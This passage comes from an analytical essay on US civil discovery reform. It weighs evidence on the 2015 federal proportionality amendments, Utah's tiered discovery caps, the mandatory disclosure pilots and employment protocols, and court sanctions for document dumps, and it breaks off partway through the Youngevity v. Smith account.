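The answers are weak evidence, but they describe cases with little discovery. Of 65 lawyers who estimated discovery's share of their case's total cost in 2019, 45 put it at 15 percent or less. The medians in 2009 were 20 percent for plaintiffs' lawyers and 27 percent for defendants'. The difference may not reflect a real fall, because the 2009 figures cover only cases with some discovery, and some of the 2019 respondents said their cases had none. Half of the lawyers said discovery costs had no effect on the likelihood of settlement, and 23 percent said the costs had made settlement more likely or had caused it.

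The institute also asked lawyers how much electronic material their own clients had produced, and seventeen answered. Eight couldn't say, seven put the amount in megabytes, one in gigabytes and one in terabytes. By the questionnaire's rough conversion, a megabyte is about 500 pages and a terabyte about 500 million. Even in a sample this small, one production could have been larger than all the others combined. An average over such cases would be almost useless for estimating a typical one, and a survey of a few hundred lawyers could easily miss the very large productions.

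### Counting the opinions and reading them

Unlike survey results, judges' published opinions don't depend on who responds. Baicker-McKee (2017), in *Mountain or Molehill?*, found a "staggering" change, at least in the short term, in how often parties and courts used proportionality to narrow or refuse discovery that was relevant but too burdensome. He said the data could not show whether the change would last, and he called the data on the other 2015 amendments "more mundane". Kroll Ontrack, which sells electronic discovery services, put the increase in proportionality opinions at 60 percent in its *2016 Ediscovery Case Law*.

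Totals like these can rise for reasons other than the amendments. According to Sherman's *The Number of E-Discovery Decisions Have Nearly Doubled Since 2019*, judges issued 2,886 decisions on electronic discovery in 2019 and 4,202 in 2020. That 46 percent increase came more than four years after the amendments took effect. In 2024 the number of decisions fell by 9 percent from the year before, although new civil cases in the federal district courts rose by 22 percent. If the total can change this much without a new discovery rule, a rise in 2016 is weak evidence of what the new rule did. Baicker-McKee's finding is a little stronger because it concerns the reason for narrowing a request, which is what the amendment specifically addressed.

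Zambrano (2018), in *Judicial Mistakes in Discovery*, checked whether judges were using the right rule. Of about 1,000 published discovery decisions from 2016, more than 93 percent mentioned the new proportionality standard. About 7 percent, or at least 71 decisions, applied the old standard. Around 100 still used the phrase "reasonably calculated", which the committee had deleted. Campbell complained about this in one of his own rulings that year.

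Zambrano suspected that judges were copying the mistakes from lawyers' briefs. He compared 157 of the decisions, some with the error and some without, with the briefs in each case. About 12 percent of the decisions stated the old rule when the briefs did, compared with 3 percent when the briefs were correct. Most judges who received a faulty brief therefore still applied the right rule. He also tested other explanations, such as the judge's seniority and workload, and found that magistrate judges, the junior federal judges who handle many discovery disputes, made the error less often than district judges. He called the study preliminary.

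The 93 percent figure is the more important one for assessing the amendments' effect. It shows that judges adopted the new wording within about a year, but not that they decided anything differently. Zambrano classified the decisions by the standard they stated or applied, and a judge can cite the new rule and then reason as before.

Klonoff read every published opinion he could identify from December 2015 to April 2018 in which one side of a proposed class action had asked the court to compel discovery, about 135 in all. He chose class actions, where one suit may cover thousands of people's claims, because plaintiffs in these cases make some of the largest discovery demands. A strict new limit should be easy to see there. But the large number of claimants also makes a large search easier to justify.

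Klonoff concluded that the amendment had "little impact". Judges wrote that the principles were not new and kept citing pre-2015 cases. They generally did not make the requesting party prove proportionality. As before the amendments, they told the lawyers to confer or ordered a search of a small sample first. They were especially generous with discovery about whether the case should proceed as a class action. When a party lost, Klonoff often attributed it to poor lawyering. He thought nearly every dispute would have come out the same way under the old rule.

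Klonoff also considered the small number of opinions significant because critics had predicted an avalanche of motions. He cites a count of 2,354 class actions that reached the federal courts in the first half of 2007. At that rate, there would have been roughly one published opinion for every 84 cases in the period he studied. But judges resolve many discovery disputes in unpublished orders, as he acknowledges, or by telephone, so the number of disputes could have risen without appearing in his set.

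His study has two further weaknesses. First, Klonoff served on the advisory committee from 2011 to 2017 and helped adopt the amendments. The committee had said all along that it was changing little, so he was testing his own committee's prediction as well as the critics'. He discloses his role and calls the study anecdotal rather than empirical. Second, he had to judge for himself what each court would have done under the old rule. He is an experienced reader of such cases, and his judgment is probably right for many of them, but another reader might have disagreed about the close ones.

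### How all of them could be right

The warehouse supervisor in the earlier example wants five years of email from ten managers. Suppose a judge in 2014 would have called her request overbroad and limited it to three managers and six months, and a judge in 2016 orders the same search but calls the request disproportionate. Baicker-McKee would count this as another case of a court using proportionality to narrow discovery. Zambrano would classify the decision as compliant. Klonoff would find that the amendment made no difference. The supervisor's lawyer, who had to argue about six factors to get the same emails, might tell the institute that costs had gone up.

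All four could be accurate, because an amendment can change the reasons judges give without changing what they order. This seems only to extend the committee's aim of making judges notice the proportionality factors.

Readers can also make the opposite error, because the opinions can look the same even when plaintiffs are getting less. Suppose that before 2015 judges in a certain kind of case would typically allow a search of ten managers' email. Plaintiffs ask for twelve, companies offer eight, and judges side with each about half the time. After the amendment takes effect, judges begin to allow only five. Once the lawyers learn this, plaintiffs ask for seven, companies offer three, and judges again side with each about half the time. Plaintiffs now get half as much, but their success rate hasn't changed. A careful reader might notice that fewer managers' email was being searched, but real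 cases differ so much in size that this would be hard to see.

Klonoff recognised that plaintiffs might be filing fewer lawsuits, conceding more in negotiations, or sending narrower requests, and that published opinions would reveal none of this. The institute's larger survey offers only weak evidence on whether requests have narrowed. Few lawyers said that parties start with the most important material, which doesn't suggest that plaintiffs are asking for less. But the institute asked only about the order, and a party can send a narrower request without putting the most important material first.

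The two sources also differ on who has to show that a request is proportional. Klonoff found that courts did not place this burden on the requesting party, but 53 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers told the institute that courts always or usually required that party to show proportionality first. One respondent's comment may reconcile these findings. This lawyer wrote that courts dislike discovery disputes, so the burden often falls "implicitly" on whoever asks the judge to compel an answer, even though the rule says otherwise. A court's opinion could therefore state the rule correctly even if the plaintiff had already done most of the work of showing proportionality.

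A researcher might try to get around these difficulties with an interrupted time series, for example by counting motions to compel discovery in each month for several years before and after December 2015, fitting a trend to the earlier months, and checking whether the later ones depart from it. The amendments are poorly suited to this method. Several changes took effect on the same day, so any of them could have caused a jump. Many districts also have local rules, and many judges have standing orders, that add to the federal rules and change at different times. Respondents from Michigan, Massachusetts and New Hampshire told the institute that their courts had already required much of what the amendments introduced. The amendments may have had no detectable effect in those places, and combining them with other districts would make a real effect elsewhere look smaller.

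Lawyers still disagree about what the amendment did. Bellas and Bozeman (2021), in *Stopping the Proportionality Distortion*, published by the plaintiffs' bar, call it "bland" and accuse some defendants of exaggerating it to avoid their obligations. Clements (2025), a defence lawyer, writes in *10 Years After the Rule Changes on Proportionality* that companies still face oppressive discovery and that many courts don't analyse the six factors thoroughly. All three are advocates, and each side describes the amendment in the way that would help its case. Clements is probably right that some opinions discuss the factors only briefly, but Campbell said in 2015 that judges need not go through every one.

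### Nobody counted the irrelevant documents

These studies measure what judges write, how often they write it, and what lawyers remember. None measures the density of relevant material in what parties produce, or whether parties bury it in irrelevant material. The institute's larger survey covers requests, objections, withholding and costs, but not whether the lawyers had received masses of irrelevant material.

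A limit on requests could improve density as a side effect. Suppose that 500 of the 45,000 emails the supervisor asked for bear on her dismissal, and that 400 of those are among the 4,500 in the judge's narrower search. If the company hands over everything the search finds, then:

| | Full request | Narrowed request |
|---|---|---|
| Emails handed over | 45,000 | 4,500 |
| Relevant emails among them | 500 | 400 |
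| Density | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| Hours to read them all, at 50 an hour | 900 | 90 |
| Reading time per relevant email | 108 minutes | 13.5 minutes |

The supervisor's lawyer finishes in a tenth of the time but never receives 100 of the relevant emails, and the most damaging one may be among them. The gain also depends on whether the company keeps to the narrower search. If it sends all 45,000 emails because it collected them before the judge ruled and does not want to pay anyone to sort them, the share of relevant emails is 1.1 percent again. The judge's opinion would be the same in either case, so Baicker-McKee, Zambrano and Klonoff would all have recorded the same result.

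Court-ordered sampling could produce figures on density. When a judge orders a sample, someone reads a small part of a collection to see whether the rest is worth searching. If a collection holds 45,000 emails and 5 in a random sample of 450 are relevant, the best estimate for the whole collection is 500. With so few hits, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 1,170. Still, a researcher who gathered such results from a few hundred cases could compare them across years and types of case. But there might be few results to gather. In the institute's smaller survey, only 2 of the 21 lawyers who described their discussions about collecting electronic records said they had talked about sampling.

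However, sampling would not reveal burying. A single damaging email among the 45,000 has a 1 in 100 chance of being in that sample. Two productions can also have the same density even if only one contains a damaging memo. To measure burying, a researcher would have to know that the memo existed and whether the other side found it. The people most likely to know it existed usually work for the party it damages, which doesn't want to discuss it.

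### What the committee chose to measure

Reda's *Producing Procedural Inequality Through the Empirical Turn* argues that gaps in the evidence result partly from how the committee thinks about evidence. Critics in the 1980s accused the committee of changing the rules without knowing how lawsuits worked, and it responded by commissioning data. In Reda's view, it then used the data to present the 2015 amendments as neutral, even though any limit on discovery helps whoever already holds the documents. It treated information as either empirical data or impressions, misread some of the data, and never systematically collected qualitative evidence. Reda argues that people who want a neutral answer will avoid asking openly whose interests a rule should favour, and does not accuse the members of bad faith.

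In the survey, 54 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers called the new rule's effect unfair, while 43 percent of defence lawyers called it fair. More data on the cost of discovery would not settle this disagreement. The two groups may agree about what happened but disagree about how much a company should have to spend so that a former employee can prove her case. Cost data can also unintentionally bias the discussion, because a company can add up its lawyers' bills but nobody can measure the value of a memo that the other side never saw.

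But data also helped opponents of the amendment. Without the 2009 survey, they would have had only their own impressions with which to answer the defence lawyers' complaints. Reda still wants the committee to use data, to plan its questions more carefully, and to collect structured accounts of how litigation works.

Such accounts would be more useful for studying how parties bury documents than another questionnaire about costs. A lawyer who found a crucial memo after months of reading could explain where it was, what surrounded it, and whether the other side had sorted the documents at all, though even good interviews would not cover the memos that nobody found.

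## Utah's numerical caps and the federal test of compulsory disclosure

The federal committee withdrew the tighter caps it had drafted in 2013, so the 2015 amendments can't show what such caps do. Utah's state courts, however, have sorted civil cases into three tiers by the amount at stake since November 2011, and they cap the questions, document requests and deposition hours allowed in each tier. Utah began requiring each side to disclose certain evidence automatically at the same time, which makes the effects of the caps hard to isolate. Federal courts later tried compulsory disclosure without adding caps.

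### Three tiers

Utah had modelled its discovery rules on the federal ones, but by 2011 the committee responsible for Utah's rules thought this had been a mistake. It wrote that the federal rules suited complex cases with large sums at stake, that most Utah cases were simpler and involved less money, and that many people could no longer afford to sue. The National Center for State Courts, a research organisation that evaluated the reform in 2015, lists the limits that the committee's new Rule 26 set for each side.

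| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount at stake | $50,000 or less | Between $50,000 and $300,000 | $300,000 or more |
| Interrogatories | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Document requests | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Requests for admission | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Deposition hours, non-expert witnesses | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| Time to finish discovery of facts | 120 days | 180 days | 210 days |

Cases that aren't about a sum of money, such as divorces, go in Tier 2. The federal limits are much looser, at 25 interrogatories and up to 70 hours of depositions per side.

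The caps were part of a larger change. According to IAALS's *A Year Later, Utah's Revised Civil Rules Inspire High Hopes*, Utah went from allowing discovery unless a rule or judge forbids it to forbidding discovery unless a rule or judge allows it. The requesting party must justify each request, and a judge can order that party to pay for it. Each side must also disclose, without being asked, the documents it may offer as evidence, the names of its witnesses, and a description of what each witness will say. A party can't use evidence it discloses late.

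The automatic duty, like its federal counterpart, covers only what a party may want to use. If the warehouse supervisor from the earlier example sued in Utah, her former employer would not have to volunteer a memo in which it admitted dismissing her for complaining about the forklifts. The penalty for late disclosure is exclusion of the evidence, which would not deter the company because excluding the memo would help its case.

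A party that needs more than its allowance can ask the judge for "extraordinary discovery" or agree on it with the other side. In both cases the parties must certify that the extra discovery is proportional and that their clients have approved a budget for it. Under the Utah Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 29. Stipulations regarding disclosure and discovery procedure*, the parties file their agreement, or stipulation, after using up the standard allowance. They need the judge's approval only if the extra discovery would interfere with a court-ordered deadline or a hearing or trial date. The only change to Rule 29 in Utah Courts' *Rules of Civil Procedure* (2026), a notice inviting public comment, is a corrected cross-reference.

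### Settlements before and after

The National Center for State Courts compared all 52,649 civil cases subject to the rule that were filed in the first half of 2011, before the reform, with the 47,513 filed in the first half of 2012. It followed each case until it ended or until 30 June 2014. Most of the analysis covers only the 9,474 cases from 2011 and 7,555 from 2012 in which the defendant filed an answer, because discovery seldom takes place without one. More than half of these answered cases were debt collection.

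Settlement rates barely changed in small debt cases or in family cases. Elsewhere they rose by 13 to 18 percentage points.

| Share of cases that settled | Answer filed, 2011 | Answer filed, 2012 | No answer, 2011 | No answer, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, except debt collection | 30% | 43% | 7% | 11% |
| Tier 2, except family cases | 33% | 49% | 7% | 15% |
| Tier 3 | 38% | 56% | 12% | 21% |

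The evaluators mainly credited automatic disclosure. On their account, both sides now learned enough about the evidence early on to negotiate sensibly.

The last two columns make that harder to believe. The reform should have had little effect in cases without an answer, but settlement rates rose there too, by 4, 8 and 9 points. The evaluators suggest a "shadow effect", in which defence lawyers who knew about the new restrictions began negotiating as soon as they received the complaint. That's possible, but the same pattern would appear if something unrelated to discovery was making Utah litigants settle more in 2012, when the state was still recovering from a recession. If we treat the cases without an answer as a rough control group and subtract their increase, a rise of 8 or 9 points remains in each tier.

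The mix of cases also changed a great deal. Among Tier 2 cases with an answer, excluding family cases, the evaluators counted 18 tort cases out of 247 in 2011 and 152 out of 374 in 2012. Tort cases are mostly claims over injuries and damaged property, and they commonly settle. If 60 percent of tort cases and 31 percent of the others had settled in both years, the overall rate would still have risen from 33 to 43 percent, which is most of the way to the 49 percent that the evaluators observed. The 60 and 31 are invented, and the true figures could be closer together. But the evaluators' settlement figures don't separate tort cases from the rest, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

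The 2011 baseline may also be unrepresentative. The evaluators found that Tier 2 outcomes in cases from fiscal year 2008 were closer to those of 2012 than to those of 2011, so part of the apparent improvement in that tier may have been a return to normal.

### Speed, cost and the ten-year follow-up

Cases also ended sooner. After 360 days, 37 percent of the 2011 cases were still open, compared with 29 percent of the 2012 cases. After 720 days, the figures were 13 and 3 percent. In Tier 2, Tier 3 and small non-debt cases, the share still open began to differ between the two groups only about a year after filing.

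Around the time Utah's courts limited discovery, they also introduced a quicker procedure for discovery disputes, reorganised their support staff and, in April 2013, made electronic filing compulsory for lawyers. Any of these changes could have shortened cases. The new discovery deadlines may have contributed less than they appear to, because lawyers mostly missed them. In the evaluators' survey, lawyers whose cases had gone through discovery reported finishing it on time in 38 percent of Tier 1 cases, 25 percent of Tier 2 cases and none of the Tier 3 cases. Only 19 percent of the lawyers surveyed replied, and the evaluators suspected that those with slow cases were more likely to reply.

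Few of these lawyers thought the restrictions had saved money. In Tier 3, 53 percent disagreed that the restrictions had lowered discovery costs and 17 percent agreed, and the answers in the other tiers were only slightly more favourable. The evaluators also asked lawyers how long each task takes in a typical case, but they had no earlier figures for comparison. *Benefits and Costs of Civil Justice Reform*, a later National Center for State Courts paper on several states, acknowledges that the savings were difficult to quantify. Nobody seems to know whether Utah's caps made lawsuits cheaper, which was their purpose.

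The organisation later studied Utah again, using cases filed from 2013 to 2019. The State Justice Institute's *Utah 10-Year Retrospective on Utah Civil Discovery Reforms* (2024) summarises the interim results. Discovery disputes had continued to decline, but much of the gain in speed was gone. Tier 1 and Tier 3 cases still ended sooner than before the reform, but Tier 2 cases took longer than in 2011. Lawyers complained that judges enforced the deadlines and limits inconsistently, and more than half said they would prefer strict enforcement. The tiers were still in force, so the early gain in speed was probably due in large part to the attention that judges and lawyers paid to a new rule. Hannaford-Agor and Hamilton explain in the study's final report, *The Longer-term Impact of Civil Justice Reform* (2025), that they surveyed lawyers because court filings contain little evidence of how lawyers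 adapt.

### Pleading into a higher tier

A plaintiff in effect chooses her tier by stating how much she is suing for. If the supervisor's claim is worth about $45,000, she belongs in Tier 1, where she can't ask the company any written questions and has three hours to question all of its witnesses. If she asks for $50,001 instead, she gets 10 written questions, twice as many document requests and 15 hours. Claiming the extra $5,001 costs her nothing, and it may not even be dishonest, since nobody knows at that stage what a jury would award.

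The National Center for State Courts expected some plaintiffs to claim more in order to reach a higher tier, and it found signs that they had. The 2011 cases had no tiers, so the evaluators assigned them according to the amount in the complaint. On that basis, the share of answered cases in Tier 1 fell from 66 to 61 percent. The share hardly changed for debt collection cases, because a creditor usually knows the size of the debt. But among tort cases, the share in Tier 1 fell from 74 to 41 percent, and the share in Tier 3 rose from 10 to 25 percent. Hardly anyone amended a complaint to change tiers, so the evaluators concluded that lawyers were choosing the higher figure from the start.

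As a check, the evaluators looked at what courts eventually awarded. Excluding family cases, 31 percent of Tier 2 judgments were for less than $50,000 in 2011, and 48 percent were in 2012. The increase suggests that many small cases had moved up to Tier 2, but the share had already more than doubled before Utah had any tiers for plaintiffs to game, since a similar check of cases from fiscal year 2008 had found only 12 percent. If larger cases had become more likely to settle, that would also have made the remaining judgments smaller.

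Gaming still seems likely, because the incentive is obvious and the shift in tort cases is so large, but its extent is much less certain. The number of tort cases with an answer nearly quadrupled between the two samples, from 116 to 435, and the added cases may really have been bigger. The ten-year study found a growing tendency to put tort cases in Tier 3, which could be further gaming or could partly reflect medical bills and wages that rose while the dollar thresholds did not change.

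### Agreements around the caps

If the caps were too tight, one would expect many requests for more discovery, but there were few. The evaluators counted 99 stipulations for extraordinary discovery and 31 contested motions, and reported these as 0.9 and 0.4 percent of cases. Ninety-nine is 1.3 percent of 7,555 cases, so perhaps some cases had more than one stipulation. Judges issued 64 orders on these filings and refused the request in four.

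Averages over all cases are misleading here because so many of the cases were small debts. In Tier 3 there were 35 stipulations and 8 motions in 220 cases, or about one for every five cases. The caps were evidently too low fairly often in these larger disputes, where most document dumps presumably occur. *Utah Law Developments*, in the state's bar journal, had reported lawyers' concern that the new rule did not fit large, complex cases. According to an agenda from Utah Courts (2023), a committee drafting rules for a new business court planned to discuss eliminating the tiers there and requiring a judge to approve any extraordinary discovery.

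The evaluators saw two possible explanations for the small number of filings in ordinary cases. The standard allowance might be enough, or lawyers might be agreeing to exceed it without telling the court. Judges in the focus groups strongly suspected the second. They thought lawyers routinely made such agreements at the start of a case and filed them only if they ran out of time.

The survey gives some support to the first explanation. Neither side conducted formal discovery in about a third of the Tier 1 and Tier 2 cases, and in the rest, reported compliance with the numerical limits was generally above 90 percent. The worst figure was for Tier 1 plaintiffs, 12 percent of whom sent interrogatories although the limit was zero. But the lawyers were reporting on their own compliance, and their memories were poor. In 21 cases, court records showed a stipulation that the lawyers had not mentioned,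 and another 16 lawyers remembered a stipulation that the records did not contain.

The caps still have some use despite unfiled agreements, because a party who doesn't want more discovery can refuse to sign, and the opponent then has to persuade a judge. But clients lose protection, because they were supposed to see a budget before their lawyers agreed to do more work.

### Disputes, and four pages for the judge

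Before Utah adopted the reform, some lawyers expected it to cause endless argument about what was proportional. Jefferson Gross, commenting on the proposal in Utah Courts' *Rules of Civil Procedure* (2011), called the proportionality standard subjective and predicted that it would be "another excuse not to provide discovery".

Gross was mostly wrong, at least about the number of disputes. The share of Tier 1 cases with a discovery dispute, excluding debt collection, fell from 6.2 to 1.7 percent. In Tier 3 it fell from 18.3 to 10.9 percent, although that drop was only marginally significant because there were so few cases. In small debt cases the share rose from 2.2 to 5.6 percent, possibly because collection lawyers had started filing the same motion in case after case. Disputes also reached the court sooner, after about six months on average instead of twelve. These figures cover only filed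 disputes, however, and a plaintiff with few requests to enforce has fewer occasions to file one.

Judges similarly explained that less discovery left less to disagree about, and that lawyers had learned to "pick your battles". The judges also liked the new procedure for disputes, which began as a local rule in one district and became a statewide rule in January 2013. The party with a complaint files a statement of no more than four pages instead of a motion with a long brief. The other side has five days to reply, also in no more than four pages, and the judge then holds a hearing by telephone.

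The four-page limit restricts how much the decision-maker must read, and judges in the focus groups found it helpful not to "wade through" long briefs. Lawyers were less sure. Among those whose court records confirmed a dispute, 48 percent agreed that the short statements gave the judge enough information and 26 percent disagreed, but those percentages rest on only a few dozen lawyers. The limit works only because the dispute is narrow. The judge has to decide whether the company must search two more mailboxes, and doesn't have to read what is in them.

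### Five requests, any number of pages

The judges in the focus groups thought the reform had helped small law firms, because large firms could no longer "bury" them with excessive discovery requests. But limits on requests don't stop a large firm from producing an enormous number of documents in answer to a small firm's own requests.

Utah limits the number of document requests, unlike the federal rules, but a single request can cover any number of documents. A request for all documents about a company's forklifts, which could produce a million pages, counts the same as a request for last March's inspection report.

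The cap may even encourage broad requests. Suppose the supervisor has a Tier 1 claim and wants 12 kinds of record. If she could send 12 narrow requests, she might receive 1,200 documents, of which 600 are relevant. She can send only five, so she combines several categories and asks for everything about the forklifts or her dismissal. She then receives 12,000 documents, including the same 600 relevant ones.

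| | 12 narrow requests | 5 broad requests |
|---|---|---|
| Documents handed over | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Relevant documents among them | 600 | 600 |
| Density | 50% | 5% |
| Hours to read them all, at 50 an hour | 24 | 240 |

The numbers are invented. As a safeguard, Utah's rules let the company object that a broad request is disproportionate, and she would then have to justify it. But the company has no reason to object if handing over everything is cheaper than sorting it.

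We don't know whether any of this happened in Utah. Lawyers there seldom file their discovery requests with the court, so the National Center for State Courts had to survey them. It asked for the number of requests and the hours of depositions, but its findings don't include how many pages were produced or how many of those were relevant.

### Other states

According to the State Justice Institute, Utah was the first state to write proportionality into its discovery rules. Some lawyers hoped the federal courts would copy it. *New Utah Rule 26*, a 2012 law review article, called the rule a blueprint and proposed federal amendments based on it. The federal committee adopted proportionality in its 2015 amendments but not Utah's tiers.

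Pettit-Toledo's *The Politics of Proportionality in State Civil Rulemaking* surveys all fifty states and finds that some adopted a proportionality rule before 2015, some did so between 2015 and 2020, some kept their existing rules and some rejected the idea. Pettit-Toledo sympathises with critics who distrusted the federal rulemakers because so many of them came from the corporate defence side.

In March 2026, Arkansas was still considering whether to add proportionality to its Rule 26, a proposal that business and defence groups supported. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Comment by leading business and defense bar groups supporting amendments* (2026) also requested the federal wording on allocating expenses. Plaintiffs' and defence lawyers have had much the same argument about the federal rule, so a state's decision to adopt proportionality is probably better evidence of which side persuaded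 its rulemakers than of whether the rule works.

### Disclosure without new caps

In 2017 the federal trial courts in Arizona and northern Illinois began the Mandatory Initial Discovery Pilot, a three-year test of compulsory disclosure. The parties could still send discovery requests within the ordinary federal limits, but first they had to answer a standard set of questions from the court. They had to name the people likely to have relevant information, identify the relevant documents, set out the facts and legal theories behind their claims or defences, and explain how they had calculated any damages.

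The answers had to include unfavourable material, whether or not the party intended to use it. This is the main difference from Utah's automatic disclosure and the ordinary federal rule. The pilot required the forklift company to identify its memo at the start, while under the other two rules it need not disclose the memo until someone asks a question that covers it.

Arizona's state courts already had this type of disclosure, and the Federal Judicial Center made a video for the pilot in which judges and lawyers from those courts discussed how it worked. The Center published the pilot's final report, by its researchers Emery Lee and Jason Cantone, in November 2022.

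A duty to volunteer harmful documents is meant to stop parties from withholding them, but it could make burying them more attractive. A company that would once have waited to be asked now has to hand the memo over openly, break a court order by keeping it back, or disclose it among thousands of other documents. Only the last option keeps the memo hard to find without breaking an obvious rule. If a party had too many documents to list individually, the pilot's order allowed it to describe them by category. This is sensible for a party with a million emails, but a description such as "emails among warehouse managers, 2012 to 2016" would cover the memo without drawing attention to it.

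### The employment protocols

Lee and Cantone had already studied a narrower version of the idea. After the 2010 Duke conference, a group of lawyers for employees and employers drew up a standard list of what each side should hand over when a worker sues over a dismissal or similar treatment. Both sides had to hand over the listed material within 30 days of the employer's first formal response, and could then send discovery requests as usual. The group finished these protocols in November 2011, and about 75 federal judges chose to use them.

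*Initial Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases Alleging Adverse Action* (Cantone and Lee, 2018) compared 869 cases under the protocols with 873 randomly selected employment discrimination cases from other federal districts.

| | Protocol cases | Comparison cases |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the end of the case | 11.5 months | 10.2 months |
| Cases that settled | 48% | 45% |
| Cases with any discovery motion | 22% | 31% |
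| Motion to compel discovery | 10% | 12% |
| Motion for a protective order | 12% | 25% |

The protocol cases took slightly longer to end, but nearly two thirds of those the researchers identified came from Connecticut. Without that district, the medians were 10.6 and 10.2 months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cantone and Lee point out that some discovery, such as a deposition or two, was still likely to follow the first exchange, which may limit how much time an early start can save. Writing about an earlier round of the study, Lee and Cantone (2016) mention that some parties had clearly postponed the exchange while they tried to settle.

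Most of the drop in discovery motions comes from fewer requests for protective orders. The protocols came with a model protective order, which judges in Connecticut typically issued at the start of a case without being asked, so parties seldom needed to request one. Many requests for protective orders are also uncontested. Motions to compel, which are better evidence of disagreement, were almost equally common in the two groups.

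Even that figure averages two very different rates. Parties filed motions to compel in 14 percent of the protocol cases in Connecticut and 5 percent of those elsewhere, compared with 12 percent of the comparison cases. Outside Connecticut, early disclosure may have prevented some disputes, or the judges who volunteered for the experiment may have had other ways of controlling them, such as settling them by telephone. Cases were not randomly assigned to the protocols, and Cantone and Lee call the results on motions "difficult to interpret".

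### Can the two devices be separated?

To measure the separate effects of caps and disclosure, a researcher would want four groups of similar cases: one with neither, one with only caps, one with only disclosure, and one with both. The Utah evaluation compares cases that had neither with cases that had both. The employment study compares cases that had only disclosure with cases that had neither, though the ordinary federal rules applied to both groups. There is no group with only caps. New Hampshire's reform doesn't supply one, because the state introduced automatic disclosure together with a requirement to plead facts in more detail.

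Subtracting the federal result from Utah's would not isolate the effect of the caps, because "disclosure" covers different duties in the two places. In Utah, parties must show the other side the evidence they plan to use, while in the federal employment cases they had to hand over the records on a list negotiated by lawyers for both sides. The cases also differ, since more than half of the answered ones in Utah were about debts.

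Still, the employment study casts some doubt on the Utah evaluators' conclusion that automatic disclosure was the main reason settlements rose by 13 to 18 points. If early information has such a strong effect on settlement, it should have had some effect in the employment cases, where the employer typically holds most of the evidence and the protocols made it hand over a good part of that within weeks. The settlement rate there was only 3 points higher. Perhaps employment cases are unusual, or perhaps Utah's caps encouraged people to settle by leaving them less to do in the meantime. But the change in the mix of cases and the rise among cases without an answer seem more likely to explain much of Utah's increase.

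A reduction in disputes is better supported, although each study's count of disputes has its own problem. Neither study measured density or could show whether a party had hidden a damaging document in a large production. Disputes could fall because parties bury fewer documents, or because they bury them successfully and the other side finds nothing to file a motion about.

Utah's caps might even help a party that wants to hide a document among many others. In Tier 1, the supervisor can make only five document requests, but the company can produce as many pages as it likes in response. The easiest way to find one memo among 12,000 documents is to ask somebody where to look. A written question can establish which managers discussed the dismissal, and a witness at a deposition may mention the name of a file or the month of a meeting, which she can then search for. But Tier 1 allows her no written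 questions and only three hours of depositions.

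## Sanctions for document dumps in Youngevity v. Smith and Murphy v. Piper

Neither the federal rules nor Utah's tiers limit how many pages a party may hand over, so a party that receives a document dump has to complain to a judge afterwards. In *Youngevity v. Smith*, a 2017 ruling in California, a company produced about 4.2 million pages without reviewing them, and the judge ordered it to redo the production properly. In *Murphy v. Piper*, a 2018 ruling in Minnesota, a state agency delivered 2.6 million pages a few weeks before the deadline for depositions, and the judge refused any sanction. The judges mainly considered whether the documents fell outside the complaining party's requests and whether the other side had broken an agreement or an order. The difference in size mattered little.

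### The rules a complaining party can use

Rule 34(b)(2)(E), reprinted in FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34*, gives a party two options. It can hand documents over in the order in which it ordinarily keeps them, or it can sort and label them to match the categories in the request. Under a separate clause, if the request doesn't specify a form for electronic files, the party must produce them in the form in which it ordinarily maintains them or in one that is "reasonably usable".

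A party producing paper could keep the usual order by leaving the folders as they were in the filing cabinet, but a flash drive full of files may have no visible order. K&L Gates's *Back to Basics* describes *Venture Corp. v. Barrett*, a 2014 case in which the plaintiffs sent about 41,000 pages by flash drive and email without an index. The judge held that organisation and form are separate duties, so an agreement to accept PDFs would not have excused the lack of organisation. He expected the production to show at least which employee or company each document came from. The producing party has to prove that it kept the usual order.

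The University of Vermont tried a similar defence in 2025, in *Ware v. University of Vermont*. It had produced searchable files and argued that matching them to requests would be "busy-work". According to Sidley's *Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2025), the judge agreed that the university didn't have to match them, but it then had to produce them as they were organised in its own systems. Sidley also reports a 2025 order in which a court in Illinois made the defendants organise their electronic productions by request.

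Organising documents makes them easier to find but doesn't reduce their number. The company that answered a request about one valve with its engineers' complete mailboxes could label each mailbox with its owner's name and have a fair argument that it had complied with the rule.

Rule 26(g) bears more directly on volume. It covers motive as well as burden, because the lawyer must also certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that the response isn't meant to harass, delay or needlessly increase costs. In a 2026 case described in EDRM's *EEOC to Get a Fee Award for Defendants' Discovery Failures* (2026), the court considered this "stop and think" rule before Rule 37.

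Under Rule 37(a), the receiving party first tries to settle with its opponent, then asks for an order compelling a proper production. If it wins, the opponent ordinarily pays for the motion. Boehning and Toal (2026) quote a court that called this payment "automatic" unless one of three exceptions applies, such as the opponent's position being substantially justified. Rule 37(b) allows much harsher sanctions, but only against a party that has disobeyed an order.

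| Basis | What the complaining party must show | What the judge can order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 34, enforced through Rule 37(a) | The documents came without usable order or labels, or the requests didn't cover them | A new production and the costs of the motion |
| Rule 26(g) | A lawyer signed the response without a reasonable inquiry or for an improper purpose | A sanction on the lawyer, the client or both |
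| Rule 37(b) | The other side disobeyed a court order | Costs, exclusion of evidence, dismissal or judgment |
| The court's inherent power | Abuse of the court's process, usually in bad faith | Much the same range |

### How 4.2 million pages went out unread

*Youngevity International, Corp. v. Smith et al* (2017), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, describes the history of the dispute. Youngevity sells nutritional products, cosmetics and coffee through independent distributors. In 2016 it sued Wakaya, a rival that former Youngevity distributors allegedly formed to compete with it unlawfully. Wakaya made counterclaims and sent its document requests in April 2017.

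In May the two sides agreed on how to search their electronic files. Each would propose search terms for its own files and could add terms for the other's. Each would then provide a "hit list", a count of the results for each term, so that the other side could drop terms that produced too many.

Wakaya sent its hit list on 2 June. Youngevity used it to ask for narrower terms, and Wakaya agreed to almost all the changes. Youngevity never sent its own list. It produced 1.9 million pages on 21 July and another 2.3 million on 22 August, consisting of every document that contained any of the proposed terms. On 20 September, two days before the general discovery deadline, it told Wakaya that it had not reviewed any of them. Soon afterwards it disclosed that a technical error had left out a further 700,000 documents.

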